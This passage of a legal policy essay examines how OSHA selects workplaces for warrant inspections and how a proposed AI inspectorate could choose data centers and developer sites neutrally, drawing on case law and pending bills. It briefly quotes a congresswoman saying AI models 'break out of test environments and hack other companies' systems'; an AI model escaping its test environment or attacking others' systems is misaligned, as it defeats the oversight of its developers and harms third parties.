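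For the high-rate list, OSHA sets one cut-off for manufacturing and another for everything else because injury rates vary so much between industries. The directive does not give either figure. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the main list in an earlier version of the plan included factories with a DART rate of 7.0 or more and other workplaces with a rate of 15.0 or more. A workplace could also qualify on a second rate that counted only cases with days away from work. Under that version, the Ohio plant would have made the list with six cases, but five would have given it a DART rate of 6.25, below the cut-off.

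OSHA's statistics office gives each area office, the agency's local branch, a list of workplaces in its territory. The area office uses software to draw a random batch of 5 to 50 workplaces, which OSHA calls a cycle. Staff may not pick the workplaces by hand, and they need the regional office's approval for a cycle of more than 50. They can visit the workplaces in a cycle in any convenient order, but they must open an inspection at each one before starting the next cycle, except for some they may carry over.

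The area office must delete from its list any workplace that has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months, unless OSHA has placed the employer in its program for severe violators. It must also delete government employers and members of two OSHA programs that reward good safety management, and record the reason for each deletion.

Under the previous version of the plan, OSHA conducted 652 of these inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors found more violations per visit than in OSHA's other programmed inspections outside construction, but about the same number of serious ones. This is modest evidence that injury reports lead inspectors to dangerous workplaces. Comparing the high-rate sites with the low-rate ones would be a better test, but OSHA did not publish that comparison in the directive.

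### The amputations program

OSHA renewed its emphasis program on amputations in manufacturing in June 2025. Alaska's director of labor standards, Keith (2025), in *Implementing OSHA's NEP on Amputations in Manufacturing Industries*, told the state's own inspectors to follow it and attached the federal directive, which explains how OSHA picked the industries. An industry qualified if it met any one of these tests:

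- At least 40 federal inspections between 2019 and 2023 found a violation of one of five standards on dangerous machinery. This produced 66 industry groups.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted at least 50 amputations a year from 2019 to 2022, which produced 39 groups.
- Employers reported at least 25 amputations a year to OSHA from 2019 to 2023, which produced 78 groups. OSHA halved the threshold here because its own data leave out the states that run their own programs.

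Many groups met more than one test, so the total came to 67. These groups contained 178 narrower industries. OSHA staff reviewed them by hand and removed 87 that did not seem high-risk. The remaining 91 include sawmills, commercial bakeries and metal stamping.

The three tests use counts of events rather than rates, so an industry can qualify just because it employs a lot of people. The first test also partly reflects where OSHA had already been inspecting. Staff corrected some of this in their review by hand, when they compared each industry's injury rate with the manufacturing average, but they also used their judgment about the type of work and the machinery. This discretion worries courts less than an inspector's choice in the field, because national officials applied it to whole industries before anyone had a list of companies.

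Each area office then gets a randomly ordered master list of the workplaces in its territory that belong to the 91 industries. The office may add a plant from one of those industries if local records show that machinery caused an amputation or a death there in the five years before the program took effect. After any addition, it must put the whole list into a new random order so that it cannot just place the new plant at the top. OSHA's *Scheduling System for Programmed Inspections* (1995), which current programs still cite, did not allow federal area offices to add anything to the lists it governed. They had to send new names to the national office for the following year.

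The Ohio plant could appear on both this list and the Site-Specific Targeting list. If both programs select it, inspectors should combine the visits where possible.

### Why inspectors cannot skip down the list

An official who could stop partway through a list, and could also choose the order, could inspect anyone he liked and leave out the rest. OSHA's scheduling rules prevent that combination. Yebesi (2014), in *Establishment-Targeting Lists for Emphasis Programs*, a memo to OSHA's regional administrators, allows area offices three methods:

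- They can inspect the entire list in any order, but cannot start a new list until they have dealt with every name on the old one.
- They can follow the random order and stop whenever they like.
- They can take the next batch of names in random order as a cycle and visit those workplaces in any order, as long as they finish the batch before starting another.

If the Ohio plant is on a list of 200 and the area office has time for ten inspections, the plant has a 5 percent chance of a visit under the second or third method, whatever the area director thinks of its owner. The director can decide whether inspectors go on Monday or Thursday. Yebesi defends even this discretion, arguing that reordering a cycle helps OSHA use its staff efficiently. The passage seems written with a judge in mind.

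OSHA can weight a random order toward more dangerous industries without letting anyone pick a company. For the 1995 lists, it gave each workplace in the 200 industries with the highest injury rates a random number between 0 and 1. For workplaces in the top 100 of those industries, it drew two numbers and used the larger. The second draw raised a workplace's chance of scoring above 0.9 from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), making it almost twice as likely to come near the top of the list.

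Random selection fails if an official can repeat the draw until he likes the result. OSHA's list software warns staff who try to generate a second list from the same data. But the agency also lets area offices assign random numbers themselves using a Microsoft Excel function that replaces the numbers every time the sheet recalculates. Someone could keep recalculating until a particular plant came first, and the saved file would show only the last draw. An office can avoid suspicion of this by having the national office do the draw, which the rules also allow.

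OSHA's *National Emphasis Program* (2026) on heat hazards uses the same three methods and also gives area offices less choice about when to inspect. They carry out its programmed inspections on days when the National Weather Service has issued a heat warning or advisory for the area.

### What the affidavit has to show

If the Ohio plant refuses entry, an OSHA official has to swear an affidavit, a written statement of facts for the judge. Under *Barlow's*, the affidavit has to cover the statute, the plan, and how OSHA used the plan to choose this plant.

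The official would cite section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act and attach the directive. If an emphasis program's instructions conflict with Yebesi's memo, OSHA also requires the area office to include the memo in any warrant request, so that the judge can see which rules the office followed.

The affidavit then has to explain where the criteria came from and how the plant met them. For a plant on the high-rate list, the official would need to state the cut-off for manufacturing, which is not in the directive, as well as the plant's rate of 7.5 and its source, the plant's own report for 2023. Under the amputations program, the official would need to show that metal stamping is one of the 91 industries. The plant's own injury record would not matter unless the area office had added the plant to the list because of it, so a judge could approve the inspection of a plant that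 had never had an amputation.

The affidavit should also explain how the plant went from the list to being next for inspection, including the date of the random draw, the size of the cycle, any deletions and the reasons for them, and confirmation that the office had finished the previous cycle. The area office should have all this on file, because OSHA requires it to keep the lists, cycles and supporting documents for three years after the inspections under the plan have become final orders.

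The application in *Barlow's* had none of this detail. If OSHA wrote in a modern application only that the Ohio plant "was selected under Site-Specific Targeting," it would be naming a real program, but the judge would learn almost as little about the plant.

### How courts judged the early plans

In the law review note *Permissible Scope of OSHA Inspection Warrants*, Maczynski (1981) found that no court had given a definitive list of what establishes administrative probable cause. Factors that could support a neutral plan included the industry's accident rates and the business's materials, size, safety record, and time since its last inspection.

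In *Gilbert & Bennett* (1979), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, accepted a warrant based on a plan to reduce injuries and illnesses in metalworking and foundries. The showing was strong because it connected the industry to a known hazard. In *Reynolds Metals* (1977), decided a year before *Barlow's*, a federal trial court in Virginia counted a company's place on a list of hazardous industries as one factor in favor of the warrant. Such a list explains why OSHA wants to inspect foundries, but OSHA still needs a neutral way to choose which ones, such as a random draw.

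Two other decisions relied on the employer's own history. The Second Circuit upheld a warrant in *Northwest Orient Airlines* (1978) because of the company's earlier violations. In *Pelton Casteel* (1978), as Maczynski reports it, the Seventh Circuit upheld a warrant for a company's new plant because OSHA had cited the old one over silica, a dust that damages the lungs. These cases do not clearly fit either route in *Barlow's*, because an old violation does not prove that one exists now and is not a plan. If OSHA could choose freely among all the employers it had ever cited, it could still single one out. It would have a stronger case for a warrant if a written plan covered every employer with past citations, or selected from them at random.

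Together with *Barlow's*, these decisions suggest that a judge should ask whether OSHA wrote its criteria before it chose the site, whether the criteria relate to the hazard, and whether anyone could have steered the choice.

The plan's date matters because an official could write a plan to target a company that had just refused entry. The date is easy to prove for newer local and regional programs because OSHA (2014) barred area offices from inspecting under a new program until its directive was on the agency's public website.

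The early decisions mostly concerned the connection to the hazard, and OSHA's high-rate list and amputations program would easily meet that requirement. The low-rate list is harder to defend because a plant is on it for reporting few injuries. OSHA could reply that *Camara* allowed inspections based only on the time since the last one, and that injury reports are of little use if nobody ever checks them. A court would probably accept this, but the early cases involved dangerous industries and bad records.

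Steering is the hardest of the three to rule out, and one of the rules on deletions makes it possible. Under Site-Specific Targeting, an area office must delete recently inspected workplaces from its list. Under the amputations program, it "may" delete a plant that has had an inspection under the program in the past 24 months and no reported amputations since. An official could therefore remove one plant and keep another with the same history. The office must record which names it removes, but not why it leaves others on. A company that suspected steering would need to see how the office had treated similar plants.

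### Whether judges check the data

The usual objection to plan-based warrants is that the judge sees a description of the plan but rarely examines the data behind it. OSHA's data have weaknesses. Employers report their own injuries, and in a workplace with 20 full-time employees, a single case raises the DART rate from zero to 5.0, which can make a small firm look dangerous. The current directive relies on 2023 figures and will remain in use until May 2027 unless OSHA replaces it. In 2014, OSHA was taking each workplace's industry, size and address for emphasis programs from a commercial database, and Yebesi warned that some entries might be wrong and some businesses might have closed. The judge normally hears only from OSHA at this stage, and the company cannot check the list because only OSHA and the state programs have access to it.

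One reply is that most of these errors do not let officials single out a workplace. A wrong industry code in a commercial database may send an inspector to the wrong plant, but no official chose that plant. Inspectors can also correct many mistakes on arrival. Under the amputations program, they must leave if the plant is not in a covered industry or has no machinery that could cause an amputation. An employer listed as failing to respond can end the visit by proving that it submitted its form. A judge who recalculated the injury statistics would come close to reconsidering the policy itself, which White said in *Camara* was not the judge's job.

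The figures from the first months after *Barlow's* also do not suggest that judges were too busy to read the applications. According to Maczynski, OSHA attempted about 11,000 inspections in that period, and fewer than 500 employers demanded a warrant. That is under 5 percent, compared with the 15 percent refusal rate that Mulchay had used to estimate the burden on magistrates.

The reply works for honest mistakes in the data, but it is less convincing when the judge never sees the number that put the company on the list. The Ohio plant belongs on the high-rate list only if the cut-off is 7.5 or lower, and the random draw protects it only if the area office kept the first result. A judge could check both without any statistics by looking at the cut-off, the plant's rate and the dated record of the draw, which would fit on a single page. An official who cannot produce them may not have followed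 the plan.

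## A selection plan for AI facilities

An AI inspectorate could copy OSHA's dated plans, random draws and records of deletions. But it would have no injury reports to work from, and so few companies to choose among that almost any selection rule might single out one company. A court might also ask whether AI facilities are suitable for routine inspections. In *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted routine housing inspections because courts and the public had long accepted them, no other method seemed likely to find hidden dangers, and they intruded relatively little on privacy.

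### Camara's three reasons

The inspectorate's case is weakest on history. Baltimore had inspected houses for more than 150 years before *Camara*, but federal inspections of AI companies would be new. The public seems to want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But those respondents may not want officials to inspect AI facilities, and the survey doesn't measure whether courts would accept such inspections.

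Congress cannot give a new program a history of inspections, but *Barlow's* suggests that the program doesn't need one to use the relaxed warrant. The Occupational Safety and Health Act was less than eight years old when the Court decided that case, and the Court still let OSHA use the relaxed warrant. An AI company could reply that states had sent inspectors into factories since the nineteenth century, so OSHA was continuing an old practice.

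The inspectorate would have a better argument that the dangers at AI facilities are hidden. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the originals or changing how the server room looks. Internal use of an unreleased model also leaves no outward sign. Recent incidents show that the danger is real. In her office's November announcement of the outline of her bill, Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". But incidents like these do not show that a routine visit would have found the problem in time.

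Portland's housing inspectors found about one hazard for every three homes they entered. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI facilities. The FRONTIER Act would provide a little evidence of this kind by requiring the Commerce Department to give Congress an annual summary of the safety incidents it had reviewed, starting by January 2028. The results of the first round of inspections would be better evidence, but the inspectorate could not use them to justify that round.

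The government would also have to explain why other methods are not enough, and the FRONTIER Act could hurt its case. A developer could tell the judge that the bill's yearly private audits were a less intrusive alternative. Congress could address this by explaining in the statute what audits may miss. For example, the developer picks and pays its own auditor, so official visits to a sample of sites could test the quality of the audits.

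A housing inspector can check wiring against a written code. Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write its own safety framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. If those requirements were vague, an inspector might have nothing definite to check. A concrete rule, such as a requirement that two people approve any transfer of model weights, would give the inspection a clear purpose and make it easier for a judge to see why officials need to be there.

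Inspections of AI facilities would probably be much more intrusive than the housing inspections in *Camara*. A housing inspector learns little of value to competitors, while someone who sees a developer's unpublished research may learn a great deal in an afternoon. Each inspector with access to the model weights could also leak them, so a careless inspection program could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

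Congress could fix much of this by limiting routine visits to locks, access logs and training records, and by denying inspectors access to the weights. The FRONTIER Act already lets large developers restrict auditors from taking notes or from copying or removing documents. Similar limits for officials would make AI inspections more like the ones the Court approved. A judge bound by *Barlow's* would probably not reject the program for lack of history alone, but the limits on the search would matter more without that history.

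### When a rule describes one company

OSHA's amputations program covers 91 industries, so its criteria rarely identify a particular employer. An AI plan would cover far fewer companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft from June would have covered firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix.

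A plan that told inspectors to visit the developer with the most capable model would in effect name a single company. Only one developer would meet that description, and the officials who wrote the plan would know which one.

The government could defend the rule by arguing that it applies to whichever company is in the lead, so inspectors would switch to another company if it overtook the first. An inspector who must visit the leading developer also lacks the discretion over sites that worried White in *Barlow's*. But someone has to decide which developer is leading. One company may have the best model for writing software and another the best for biology, so an official could change the target by changing the test. The early OSHA cases do not settle whether a plan like this is neutral, because they involved industries such as metalworking, which contain many companies.

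A fixed threshold is safer than a ranking. Every developer above it stays on the list no matter who is ahead, and new ones join when they cross it. But an official can also set a threshold with a particular company in mind. The June draft covered developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act set the revenue threshold for large developers at $50 million and added a minimum for AI spending. The sponsors may have had good reasons for the change, but with so few companies, anyone who changes the threshold can see which ones it will cover.

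The FRONTIER Act would partly limit that power. The bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would require the Commerce Department to change thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. A change could not take effect for at least 180 days. The department could only raise thresholds, so it could not lower one to catch a company that had criticized it. It could still raise one until a favored company no longer met it, or only one company did. An inspection plan that borrowed these thresholds should therefore require the inspectorate to tell the judge how many companies met the old threshold and how many meet the new one.

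The simplest way to handle the small number of covered companies is to inspect all of them. If all five developers are inspected every year, officials can't single one out by choosing whom to inspect, but they still have to decide when to go and how long to stay. OSHA's freedom to reorder visits within a cycle is harmless when officials don't know the companies, but with five well-known developers, an official could schedule one company's inspection for the week of its biggest product launch. The plan should therefore assign the weeks at random and fix the number of inspectors and days for each type of site.

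### What the plan could measure

The plan needs criteria for deciding which companies and sites it covers. Five possible criteria stand out, but each has at least one weakness.

| Criterion | Neutrality | Link to the hazard | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High once the threshold is fixed | Fairly good, but weakens as training methods improve | Moderate: the developer keeps the records |
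| Electrical power | High | Weak: many large data centers do not train AI | Low if utilities confirm the figures |
| Spending | High | Indirect | Moderate: depends on accounting |
| Tested capability | Lower: experts choose and score the tests | Strong | High if the developer knows the tests |
| Time since last inspection | Very high | Weak alone | Low if the record follows the site |

Training compute is attractive because developers and legislators already use it. But a developer could stop just short of the threshold. The 25,000-chip cluster described at the start needs about 116 days to reach it, so its owner could avoid the rule by ending the run on day 115. Better training methods are a bigger problem, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The FRONTIER Act directs the Commerce Department to consider such improvements when it reviews the threshold,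 but they would usually justify lowering it, which the department could not do.

Electrical power is harder to hide, since a utility has its own meter. If each chip in the same cluster needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster would draw 37.5 megawatts. That is above the 25-megawatt threshold in S.5054 but below the 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183, a bill on the environmental effects of AI data centers. A site could therefore train a covered model in under four months without reaching the higher threshold. Even a site that stayed just under 25 megawatts could power about 16,600 of these chips and finish the run in roughly 174 days. A lower threshold would catch more of these sites, but also many more ordinary data centers.

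A company's accounts are a reasonable guide to its size, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending so that a developer cannot hide costs in a subsidiary. But the bill also counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer near the threshold could cross it by hiring more people to test its models for danger, which is a poor reason for an inspection.

Tested capability is the criterion closest to what the inspectorate cares about. According to King & Spalding, the Secure AI Act (S.5061) would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. A federal board would write and revise the tests. But the bill does not specify how to settle disputes over the results, and experts could disagree for months about what a model could be modified to do. A developer that knew the tests could also train its model to do badly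 on them.

Secret tests would be harder for companies to game, but also harder to challenge. Under Executive Order 14409, the government will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify for voluntary testing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Secrecy may be acceptable in a program that companies can decline to join. But if an inspectorate used classified benchmarks to select sites, a company would struggle to show that officials had misapplied them, even though a judge might be able to read them in private.

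Time since the last inspection has the best legal support, because *Camara* named it as a possible standard. It helps in choosing among covered sites, but it cannot determine which sites to cover. The inspection record should be tied to the building and its use, so that a company cannot reset the time by selling a data center to an affiliate.

Combining all five into a risk score would bring back the problem of singling out, because the population is small. Suppose one developer has the most computing power, another the largest data center and a third the highest score on a biology test. An official who could adjust the weights could put any of the three first. A few broad groups, with a published reason for each, would be cruder but much easier to defend. The plan could use training compute to decide which models it covers, activity at each site to sort the sites into groups, and chance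 or elapsed time to choose which sites to inspect. Power figures could help the inspectorate check that its list was complete.

### A plan for 61 sites

Once the inspectorate has a list of sites, it could visit each one on a fixed schedule, as federal inspectors do with mines. This would leave officials the least discretion, but companies could prepare for each visit. Choosing sites at random with equal probability would make visits harder to predict, but a minor site would be as likely to be inspected as an important one. Weighting the selection by risk would direct more inspections to the sites that seem most dangerous, but the inspectorate would have to justify the weights.

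The following hypothetical plan combines these methods. It assumes a register of 61 AI facilities in the United States. Five are data centers where developers trained covered models in the past year. Sixteen are developers' offices and laboratories or data centers that run unreleased models. The other 40 are data centers that run only models already available to customers.

| Type of site | Sites | Share inspected each year | Inspections a year | Chance of no visit in five years |
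|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data centers | 5 | All | 5 | 0% |
| Offices, laboratories and data centers running unreleased models | 16 | Half, by random draw | 8 | 3% |
| Data centers running only released models | 40 | One fifth, by random draw | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 61 | | 21 | |

The inspectorate could probably inspect all 61 facilities every year. If each visit took four inspectors two weeks, 61 visits would take 488 inspector-weeks, or about 11 people each inspecting for 44 weeks a year. The 21 visits in the plan would take fewer than four people. The better argument for a smaller program is that every visit brings more people close to valuable secrets and takes up the time of the company's security staff.

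The initial shares of inspections assigned to each group are a guess. Training sites and unreleased models come first because outsiders know least about them. But a data center that runs a released model may also hold a full copy of the model's weights, which could be stolen from there. After a few years, the inspectorate should compare how many violations it finds in each group and change the shares if the guess was wrong.

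The annual draws are weakest for the group in the last row, where each data center has an 80 percent chance of not being drawn each year. If the draws are independent, its chance of not being drawn for five years in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. On average, 13 of the 40 sites would go five years without a visit, while others would get two or three. A company that learned it had a one-in-three chance of avoiding inspection for five years might put off expensive repairs.

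A company with many sites is more likely to be inspected. If one cloud provider owned ten of the 40 data centers, inspectors would have about a 92 percent chance of visiting at least one of them in a given year. One visit could reveal a weakness in all ten if the provider has the same security rules everywhere, but it would reveal less about the other sites if each building has its own manager and practices.

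A five-year rotation would ensure that every site was inspected. The inspectorate would put the 40 sites in random order at the start and inspect eight each year. But by the fifth year, the last eight could work out that they were due for inspection, and sites inspected in the first year would know that they would not be inspected again in the next four. If the inspectorate drew a new order for the second rotation, a site could go first in one rotation and last in the next, leaving about nine years between visits. Keeping the same order would fix the gap at about five years but make every later visit predictable.

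How much a predictable inspection date matters depends on what the inspectors want to see. A company that knows the year of its inspection could put off installing a new security door until shortly before. Falsifying five years of access logs would be harder, if the law required the company to keep them and inspectors could detect alterations. A rotation therefore works better when companies must keep records for a long time.

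The inspectorate could also add two random visits a year to sites it had already inspected in the current rotation. A site inspected in the first year would then have about a 44 percent chance of another visit before the rotation ended. From the second year on, the annual total would rise from 21 inspections to 23, which seems a small increase for ensuring that no operator could ever rule out an inspection. Operators of the last eight sites would still know the year of their inspection but not the week.

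### The selection paragraph of the affidavit

Suppose the inspectorate uses the simpler version of the plan, with annual draws, and a data center in the group of 40 refuses entry. An official would have to show the judge how the plan led to that address. The selection paragraph of the affidavit might read as follows, with all names, dates and exhibits invented:

> The inspectorate published its inspection plan (Exhibit A) on March 3, 2028. On December 1, 2028, it closed its register for 2029, which lists 61 AI facilities. Forty of them run released frontier models but do not train frontier models or run unreleased ones. The data center at 1200 Mill Road is in this group, according to its operator's report of October 14, 2028 (Exhibit B). Section 6 of the plan requires us to inspect eight facilities in the group each year, chosen by random draw. We gave the numbered list to our inspector general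 on December 8. We then made the draw using the state lottery numbers of December 15, as section 7 requires. Mill Road was number 23 on the list and the fifth facility drawn. Exhibit C contains the list, the lottery numbers and the calculation, so that the court can repeat the draw. We have not added or removed any facility since we closed the register. I have no evidence of a violation at Mill Road, and this application does not rely on any.

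The last sentence makes clear to the judge which route to a warrant the inspectorate is using. If the official did have a complaint about the site, omitting it would mislead the judge about why the inspectors were there.

The lottery numbers prevent the repeated draws that OSHA's spreadsheets allow, because nobody at the inspectorate controls the lottery and the inspector general has the list before the numbers are drawn. The list has to stay secret in the meantime, because anyone with the list, the lottery numbers and the published method could work out where the inspectors would go next. For the same reason, the inspectorate should ask the court to seal Exhibit C, which would reveal the other seven sites in the draw.

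The rest of the affidavit would have to cover the statute and the limits of the search. A judge could check this paragraph, which covers selection, against three exhibits in a few minutes. The inspectorate would find it harder to prove that the register was complete and that Mill Road belonged on it.

### Where the list of sites would come from

No current proposal would produce the register that the affidavit describes. The FRONTIER Act comes closest for companies. It would require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and renew it every year, or sooner if something important changed. A developer without a current statement could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it did.

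But the statement need only include the developer's principal place of business and each office it maintains in the United States. It need not include where the developer trains its models, where it stores the weights or whose data centers it rents. The inspectors at the developer's office would therefore be at an address on the list, but the pair at the data center might not be.

The registration duty would also leave out smaller frontier developers. A new company that had raised $2 billion and spent most of it on training would not have to register if it had no product and almost no revenue. That company might have a very capable model but only a small security team. The Secure AI Act would create a public registry that did not depend on revenue, but it would list models rather than buildings.

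The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), S.5054, would require operators of data centers that meet its 25-megawatt threshold to report their water and electricity use, peak demand and backup power each year. Operators of new sites would have to send estimates at least 180 days before opening, so officials would learn about a data center before anyone had trained a model there. The information would go to the federal government or to a state that chose to collect it, and most of it would become public.

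The bill does not require reports to include a site's tenants, the number or type of its chips, or whether anyone trains AI models there. It does not expressly mention a street address either, although federal agencies could perhaps add one to the reporting form. The reports would also often be out of date. A report due on December 31, 2028 would cover 2027, and a developer could have moved a training run into the building and out again since then.

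The bill excludes data centers that the federal government owns and operates only for its own use, so those sites might not appear at all. If a data center serves both the government and private customers, the White House budget office would decide how much its operator had to report and could make exceptions for national security. A cloud provider that sold computing time to both an AI developer and the Pentagon might therefore disclose much less than one with only private customers.

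The bill's definition of an "AI data center" would be a poor substitute because it leaves out buildings with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. That exclusion makes sense in a tax rule meant to encourage green construction, but if an inspectorate adopted it, a developer could avoid safety inspections by getting a data center certified.

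Other bills would set different thresholds. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) uses a threshold of 20 megawatts and also covers companies that plan to own or run a data center within five years. S.4213, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have operators report to their state on each data center with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. H.R. 9183 would require annual environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from sites above 50 megawatts that train or run AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill counts a connected group of facilities as one, so an operator could not avoid reporting by dividing a large site into small buildings. That rule is worth copying, but the 50-megawatt threshold is probably too high for a safety inspectorate.

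S.5054 would also let officials ask electric and water utilities for information about matters that operators have to report, and confidentiality agreements could not stop the utilities from answering. An inspectorate with a similar power could look for buildings that used a suspicious amount of electricity but were not on its register. The bill's penalties for false reports would be up to $100,000 a day, but King & Spalding points out that it does not name a federal regulator to collect them in states that do not enforce the rules themselves.

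A law creating an AI inspectorate should therefore set up its own register. Developers would list every site where they trained a covered model, stored its weights or ran it, including sites they did not own. Data center operators would separately list every customer they had supplied with more than a certain amount of computing power. The inspectorate could compare the two lists. If an operator listed a developer as a customer but the developer did not list the operator's data center, one of them had made a mistake or was hiding something.

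Chip makers might eventually provide a third list. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The requirement is meant to comply with export controls and does not cover data centers in the United States, but Congress could ask for something similar at home. The inspectorate would then know only where the chips were, and would still need the developer or the operator to tell it what the chips were being used for.

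The register should close on a fixed date before each draw. Otherwise, an official could discover a forgotten data center and add it just before the next round, when a smaller pool would make it more likely to be selected. A site discovered after the closing date would wait for the next register, unless the inspectorate had specific evidence of a violation there. Failure to register might be such evidence, but the inspectorate would then need a different kind of affidavit.

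## Warrants based on complaints and incident reports

A data center's failure to register might justify a specific-evidence warrant, which is based on evidence of a violation at the site instead of a neutral inspection plan. Because no plan protects the company from being singled out, judges examine the evidence more closely and usually allow a narrower search.

OSHA often seeks warrants based on workers' complaints. An AI inspectorate could also base warrants on the incident reports that developers have to file, if those reports show that someone has broken a rule.

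### How much evidence is enough

In *USA v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc.* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, said that OSHA needs specific evidence that supports a reasonable suspicion of a violation. OSHA does not have to show that a violation is probable, but the evidence must satisfy the judge reviewing the warrant application that officials believe the employer has broken a rule and are not trying to harass it.

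In 1981, the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and several western states, gave a practical reason for this low standard. An informant can usually tell whether a suspect is in a particular building, but a worker can't tell whether the dust in a factory exceeds the legal limit without measuring it. An engineer at an AI company may similarly know that a colleague copied a model's weights, but not whether a manager had approved the transfer.

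The same decision, *Marshall v. Horn Seed Co., Inc.* (1981), gives an example of insufficient evidence for a warrant. An OSHA officer swore that her office had received complaints about a seed company on two dates in November 1978. She listed the alleged hazards, which included missing respirators, a leaking diesel tank and truck drivers on drugs, but did not say who had complained or how they knew. One federal judge issued the warrant. After the company refused to honor it, another judge quashed it because the officer had not shown how her office received the complaints or that employees had made them. The Tenth Circuit agreed that probable cause was lacking, though for somewhat different reasons.

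The Seventh Circuit has required less. In *Gilbert & Bennett*, it held that OSHA's application did not have to explain how a complainant knew about a hazard or why the agency believed him. It later accepted an officer's sworn summary in place of the complaint. In *Donovan v. Fall River Foundry Co., Inc.* (1983), however, OSHA's complaint form reported silica dust in one department, but the officer swore in the application that it was "throughout the shop". Judge Pell, who wrote the opinion, would not call this an exaggeration, but he did not think a judge should issue a plant-wide warrant based on two conflicting documents. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by attaching the complaint with the complainant's name removed.

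### A fired worker and an old complaint

Sarasota Concrete, a Florida company, fired Samuel Storey on March 8, 1978. Nine days later he told OSHA that the company's cement trucks had worn tires and erratic brakes and steering. On March 23 the company refused to admit an inspector without a warrant, and OSHA did not apply for one until October 6.

In *Sarasota Concrete Company* (1981), the company argued that a former employee could not file a complaint and that the complaint in this case was out of date. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, rejected both arguments. It found that the statute did not limit OSHA to evidence from current employees and that the trucks were unlikely to have changed in six months. A federal court in Missouri had accepted eight-month-old information for a similar reason.

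How long a complaint remains useful therefore depends on what it alleges. If an engineer reports that her company has no system for approving transfers of model weights, a judge could reasonably believe months later that it still has none. If she reports that someone left the weights on an unprotected server last night, they may soon be gone, although the access logs might still show that they were there. An inspectorate that called a danger catastrophic and then waited seven months to seek a warrant would also have to explain the delay.

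### Whether one complaint opens the whole site

A complaint against Sarasota Concrete concerned only trucks, but the magistrate let OSHA inspect the company's entire workplace. The inspector found 12 violations, none involving the trucks. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission held that he should have inspected only the trucks and threw out the citation. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 1982.

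OSHA had argued that its inspectors should not have to ignore other hazards once they were inside. It also warned that employers might clean up only the area they expected inspectors to see, and that a series of narrow warrants could disrupt a business more than one thorough visit. These points are sensible, but the courts that sided with employers kept the search close to the alleged violation because a complaint, unlike a neutral plan, does not show that officials chose the company fairly.

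OSHA tried to solve the problem by making complaints part of a plan. In February 1988, an employee at a Trinity Industries tank factory in Sharonville, Ohio, complained about badly wired grinders, unsecured gas cylinders and oily floors. Under OSHA's plan, a valid complaint would lead to a full inspection if the factory also met three other conditions:

- It belonged to an industry with a high injury rate.
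- OSHA had not fully inspected its safety conditions that year or in the previous two fiscal years.
- Its own rate of injuries that cost workers time was at or above the national average, which was 4.2 for manufacturing.

OSHA got a warrant to inspect the hazards named in the complaint and read the injury records. The warrant also allowed OSHA to inspect the entire workplace if the injury rate was high enough, and the records showed a rate of 13.6.

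In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1994), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held that an employee's complaint did not justify inspecting the whole factory. Judge Boyce Martin wrote that, however objective the other conditions in OSHA's inspection plan were, an inspection under it still depended on somebody complaining. OSHA argued that it had no discretion to abuse because it could not file complaints itself. Judge Alice Batchelder responded in a concurring opinion that an employee with a grudge could cause a search just as arbitrary as one ordered by an official.

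The court did allow OSHA to read all the factory's injury records, because the law already required the company to keep them for inspectors. If the records and the limited inspection gave OSHA reason to suspect more violations, it should apply for a second warrant. This is slower than OSHA's method, but it means a complaint from an employee with a grudge can lead only to a limited inspection, unless officials find something that persuades a judge to allow a broader one.

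Martin suggested in a footnote that the result might have been different if the factory had been due for a full inspection anyway, or if the alleged hazard had spread through the whole workplace. In two cases about defective ventilation, the Ninth Circuit had allowed inspections of entire workplaces because bad air in one area was a reason to suspect the air elsewhere. At Fall River, the areas in the complaint took up 10,522 square feet of a building with more than 60,000. Concrete walls separated them from the rest, and they had their own ventilation, electricity and water. Pell saw little reason to think the same conditions existed in the rest of the building.

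Federal courts were sharply divided on whether an inspection prompted by a complaint had to be limited to that complaint, as a judge noted in OSHRC's *Carl M. Geupel Construction Co.* The Seventh Circuit held in *Burkart Randall* (1980) that it did not. But one of the two judges in the majority agreed with the result only because the hazards, which included unsanitary restrooms and inadequate fire escapes, could have been anywhere in the plant. Pell's opinion in *Fall River* later narrowed the rule. The Third Circuit sided with the employer, a Pennsylvania railcar repair company, in 1980. According to the trial court's decision, *Marshall v. North American Car Co.* (1979), the company had offered to admit inspectors without a warrant if they kept to the complaint.

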